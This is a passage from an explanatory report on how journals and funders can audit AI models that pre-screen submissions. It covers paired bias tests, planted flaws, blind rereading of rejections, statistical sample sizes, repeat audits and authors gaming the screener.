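| 0.5 points | 32 |
| 0.3 points | 88 |
| 0.2 points | 197 |
| 0.1 points | 785 |

An audit that tests prose, identity and language background has three chances of a false alarm, so keeping the overall risk at 5% raises the number of pairs needed for each feature from 88 to about 117.

Averaging several runs of each version can reduce the number of pairs needed. Suppose a single score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6. This variation then contributes 0.72 (2 × 0.36) to the variance of the difference between two single scores, out of a total of 1. Averaging five runs of each version cuts the 0.72 to 0.144 and the total to 0.424, so 37 pairs are enough. That takes 370 runs instead of 176, which is worthwhile for a journal with few suitable papers if runs are cheap.

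To test how a screener responds to prose style, an auditor needs pairs of texts that differ in style but make the same claims. Yang and Wang had a model rewrite 28 whole papers in a pilot, and none passed their checks, because the rewrites altered things like hedges and claims of novelty. They then had it rewrite single paragraphs, and 70.5% passed. An auditor should also rewrite single paragraphs, and have a person compare the versions. Using two rewriting models is also worthwhile, because earlier tests found that the choice of rewriter mattered more than whether the rewriter and reviewer came from the same company.

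Identity is easier to test because only the name, university or career record has to change. The auditor should include an anonymous version to show whether a famous name helps or an unknown one hurts.

Floridi, who has edited the journal *Philosophy & Technology* for 15 years, recommends in *The New Editorial Gatekeepers* periodic audits with papers by native and non-native English writers. The two groups of papers may differ in more than language, so a gap between their scores would be hard to interpret. A journal could instead ask authors for drafts from before and after professional language editing. Each pair would have the same content, and the unedited drafts would include real grammatical mistakes, which were missing from the earlier test of native-like and non-native-like phrasing.

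The institution should decide in advance how large an effect it will tolerate, preferably in terms of decisions. Suppose only the polished version passes the cut-off in nine of 88 pairs, and only the plain version passes in one. If polish made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The net difference of eight passes raises the pass rate by about nine percentage points, which most editors would consider unacceptable.

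If the test finds no significant effect, the confidence interval shows how large an effect could still exist. With 88 pairs and an average difference of 0.05 points, the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.26. The journal can rule out an effect of 0.3 points but not one of 0.2.

### Planting the flaws that matter most

The fifth step tests whether the model detects the errors the institution listed at the start. Thorne and colleagues asked four experienced EPSRC reviewers to assess sections of real proposals, then based the flaws they planted partly on the weaknesses these reviewers pointed out. An editor could base planted flaws on the weaknesses noted in old reviews.

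*Auditing AI peer reviewers* offers a good design. The researchers made three copies of each paper with four errors in each, and kept a clean copy to count false alarms. The 12 errors covered four types, each at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a small mismatch between the abstract and the text, a clear one two swapped digits, and a blatant one percentages that add up to more than 100. A model that catches only the blatant errors adds little, because an editor would probably notice those anyway.

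Removing material from a submission is harder than adding an error. In Yang and Wang's study, a model deleted evidence from papers, and one author inspected 20 of the results and found that six had become incoherent, for example because a heading had no text under it. A model reviewer that flagged the empty heading could get credit for detecting the missing evidence, so a person should read every altered submission before the test.

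If the model finds 30 of 50 planted flaws, its true detection rate could be from about 45% to 74%. The auditor should also check how much each flaw lowers the score, since a model can mention a serious flaw and barely lower its score.

One run per version may not show this reliably. When Thorne and colleagues had a model read whole proposals repeatedly, only 14% of the variation in its scores reflected real differences between versions, and the rest was noise. Having the model review the proposals section by section raised that share to 50%. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging ten runs would raise the 14% to about 62% and the 50% to about 91%.

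### Rereading rejections without the model's verdict

In the sixth step, experts reread a random sample of the submissions that the model rejected and say which they would send forward. The auditor mixes in submissions that passed and removes all scores, because the experts should not know which ones the model rejected. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for ordinary reviewing, in which human reviewers know that a manuscript has passed the models' screening but never see the models' scores or reasons.

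Suppose the experts reread 60 rejected submissions and would have sent none of them forward. About 5% of the model's rejections could still be wrong, because at that rate about 1 in 22 samples of 60 would contain no mistakes. If the model rejects 700 of 1,000 submissions, 5% is 35 good ones. When the experts find no mistakes in n rejections, the upper limit on the rate of false rejections is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence.

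| Rejections reread, none of them false | Highest plausible rate of false rejections |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the experts find three false rejections among the 60, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

For the journal that set a limit of 9%, a sample of 60 with no false rejections isn't enough, because the limit applies to each decision and false rejections are likely to cluster just below the cut-off. The journal should also sample papers from that range. If all 32 papers in this second sample deserved rejection, the false rejection rate near the cut-off is probably below 9%. If the experts would have sent ten of them forward, the cut-off is too high, even if the overall rate is low.

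Some rejections will look wrong only because the experts are inconsistent, as the NeurIPS committees were. The auditor should therefore mix in some papers that the journal's editors desk-rejected, also without labels. If the experts would send forward five of 60 papers rejected by the model and eight of 60 rejected by the editors, there is no sign that the model is worse than the editors.

This check should happen before any rejections go out. Times Higher Education reported that CRANE rejected half of its applications through AI triage and promised to review them all again only after academics complained.

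### Repeating the audit and publishing the results

The seventh step is to repeat the audit whenever the model or its instructions change. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three leading models with the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of planted errors they found. Replacing a one-sentence instruction with a very detailed one had very different effects on the results for astrophysics papers.

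| Model | Errors found, one-sentence instruction | Errors found, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |

An editor who improved the instructions for one model would therefore have little idea how they would affect another. The institution should record the exact model version, instructions and settings, and use a version the provider will not change without notice. Small technical changes can matter too. Yang and Wang first ran their language models with less precise arithmetic to save computing power and found that rounding errors accounted for most of the small score changes they were trying to measure.

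A full audit after every minor change would be expensive. An institution could instead keep a fixed set of 50 submissions and have the model rescore them after each change. If the scores move by more than they normally do between runs, the institution should repeat the affected tests. It should also reread a fresh sample of rejections every year, because submissions change over time even if the model stays the same.

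The last step is to publish the results and allow appeals. Authors need to know the criteria and weights, the rate of false rejections and its margin of error, the results of the paired tests, and which kinds of flaw the model misses. The institution should also say beforehand what it will do if the model fails, in terms that outsiders can check, such as "If the false-rejection rate exceeds 9%, the model will stop rejecting papers."

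Floridi recommends that an editor confirm every rejection and that authors have a simple way to request an editor's review, such as a button beside each problem the model flags. Successful appeals can reveal faults in the model, but they cannot replace the random sample, because many authors never appeal. Floridi also wants the system to learn from editors' corrections. That is sensible, but continual learning would keep changing the model, so an institution that does this should update the model at set times and test each update.

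### Past decisions as a standard

A shadow run scores a model on how closely it matches past decisions, some of which were bad. Floridi notes that *Nature* alone rejected nine submissions that led to Nobel prizes. Judging projects by their outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Rejected projects may never have happened, and Thelwall and colleagues point out that a sensible vaccine project can fail because of side effects nobody could have predicted. Repeating old decisions can also prolong past neglect, as in Trattner and LaRosa's example of a language with few speakers.

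The audit can reduce this problem by using past decisions to find disagreements instead of treating them as correct answers. Suppose the model and the old panels disagree about 60 of 400 applications. Experts can assess those 60 without knowing which decision was the model's. If they agree with the model in 25 cases, many of its supposed errors were probably the panels' mistakes. The paired tests and planted flaws don't depend on past decisions. For example, changing an author's affiliation to Harvard doesn't make the paper better, even if earlier panels favoured Harvard.

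The procedure can still miss a prejudice that today's experts share with the old panels. The institution can add readers from neglected fields and examine rejections in those fields separately, but it may not know which fields it has neglected. Passing the audit therefore shows that a model applies the institution's standards, but those standards could be unfair, which is also a weakness of screening by people.

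### Values that editors dispute or cannot state

Editors may disagree about the weights, and an average of their answers could represent nobody's view. The auditor can find out how much this matters by ranking the submissions under each editor's weights. A person should read any paper that passes the cut-off under one editor's weights but not under another's. The disagreement has little practical effect if there are only a few such papers, but if there are hundreds, the journal isn't ready to let a model reject anything.

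Someone still has to decide whose weights count. According to Research Agenda, the Metascience Unit is supporting work by philosophers of science on this question and on whether automated assessment is harder to justify in the arts and humanities.

Values that nobody has stated are harder to audit. Even 228 checks may miss what makes an experienced editor argue for an unusual paper. Steyn argues that research virtues are "amorphous, multi-faceted, and ambiguous when stated in words", and would rather develop separate, tested indicators of qualities such as rigour and novelty than ask a model for a review. Such indicators could make some criteria more precise, but they can also leave out part of what people value.

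The blind rereading can reveal some of these values if the experts give an overall verdict before they see the checklist. When they want to send forward a paper that fails the checks, the auditor can ask why and perhaps add a criterion. Other values concern the whole set of decisions. Thelwall and colleagues mention that a panel may want to fund equal numbers of qualitative and quantitative projects. Checking applications one at a time can't capture that, so the auditor also has to compare the mix of submissions before and after the model screens them. Where experts keep overruling the checklist and can't explain why, the model should only advise.

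### Authors who learn the test

Once authors know what a model rewards, they can write for it. Thelwall and colleagues warn funders about this, and Floridi expects some authors to add superficial changes or references to suit the system. A model that passes its audit could therefore become easy to fool within a year.

The institution should publish the criteria, because honest authors need to know them. It can publish the results too. To make gaming harder, it can keep the test papers and planted flaws private and replace some of them each year. It should also compare the model's scores with blind expert scores over time. If the model's average rises from 6.2 to 6.8 while the experts' average stays the same, authors have probably learned to raise the model's scores without writing better papers.

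Gaming the screener may also be harder than it seems for authors who can't test their papers on it. In Yang and Wang's study, using the simple program to choose rewrites did not detectably help find the ones that the language models preferred. Even when a language model used its own scores to pick the best of five rewrites, the gain over a random choice was less than two points out of 100. But these rewrites changed only one paragraph and had to preserve its claims. Authors who overstate their results could gain more, so an audit should include some versions that exaggerate the results.

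### Who should run the audit

Neither the company that sells the model nor the staff who chose it should run the audit, since both have reasons to want the model to pass. The auditor should have no stake in the result, and needs access to confidential submissions and some statistical skill. UKRI's Metascience Unit partly fits because it produces evidence and leaves policy to others. But it works for the funder whose model it would be testing, so outside researchers should be able to check its results.

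UKRI has already given outsiders access through the secure system that Thelwall and colleagues used. Only UKRI's technicians could install software on it, which limited the number of analyses. A funder that wants a thorough audit therefore has to provide technical help as well as data.

The audit also takes roughly 214 hours of expert time. Reading 100 submissions twice takes 100 hours at half an hour per reading. Having two experts reread 60 rejected and 60 accepted submissions takes another 60 hours at 15 minutes each. Checking 176 rewritten papers at ten minutes each and 50 planted flaws at half an hour each adds about 54 hours. An editor who spends ten minutes on a first look at each paper needs 167 hours for 1,000 submissions, so at a journal that receives that many a year, the audit would take more time than the model could save on first looks in a year. At a conference with 20,000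 submissions, the same audit would take little time compared with the first looks.

Smaller journals could share some of the work. A publisher could run the paired and planted-flaw tests once for many of its journals, provided the journals use the same model and instructions. Each journal's editors would still have to set their own weights and reread their own rejections. The Open University describes an 18-month project, due to start in December 2026, that will test AI-assisted review for vulnerabilities to manipulation and produce tools for publishers and funders. Its partners include Springer Nature and the "la Caixa" Foundation.

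The auditor should report to whoever is responsible for the decisions. Thelwall and colleagues point out that UKRI now largely leaves funding decisions to academics, and that replacing reviewers with models would shift this responsibility to the funding councils. A council that lets a model reject applications should therefore name a person who can switch the model off if it fails the audit.
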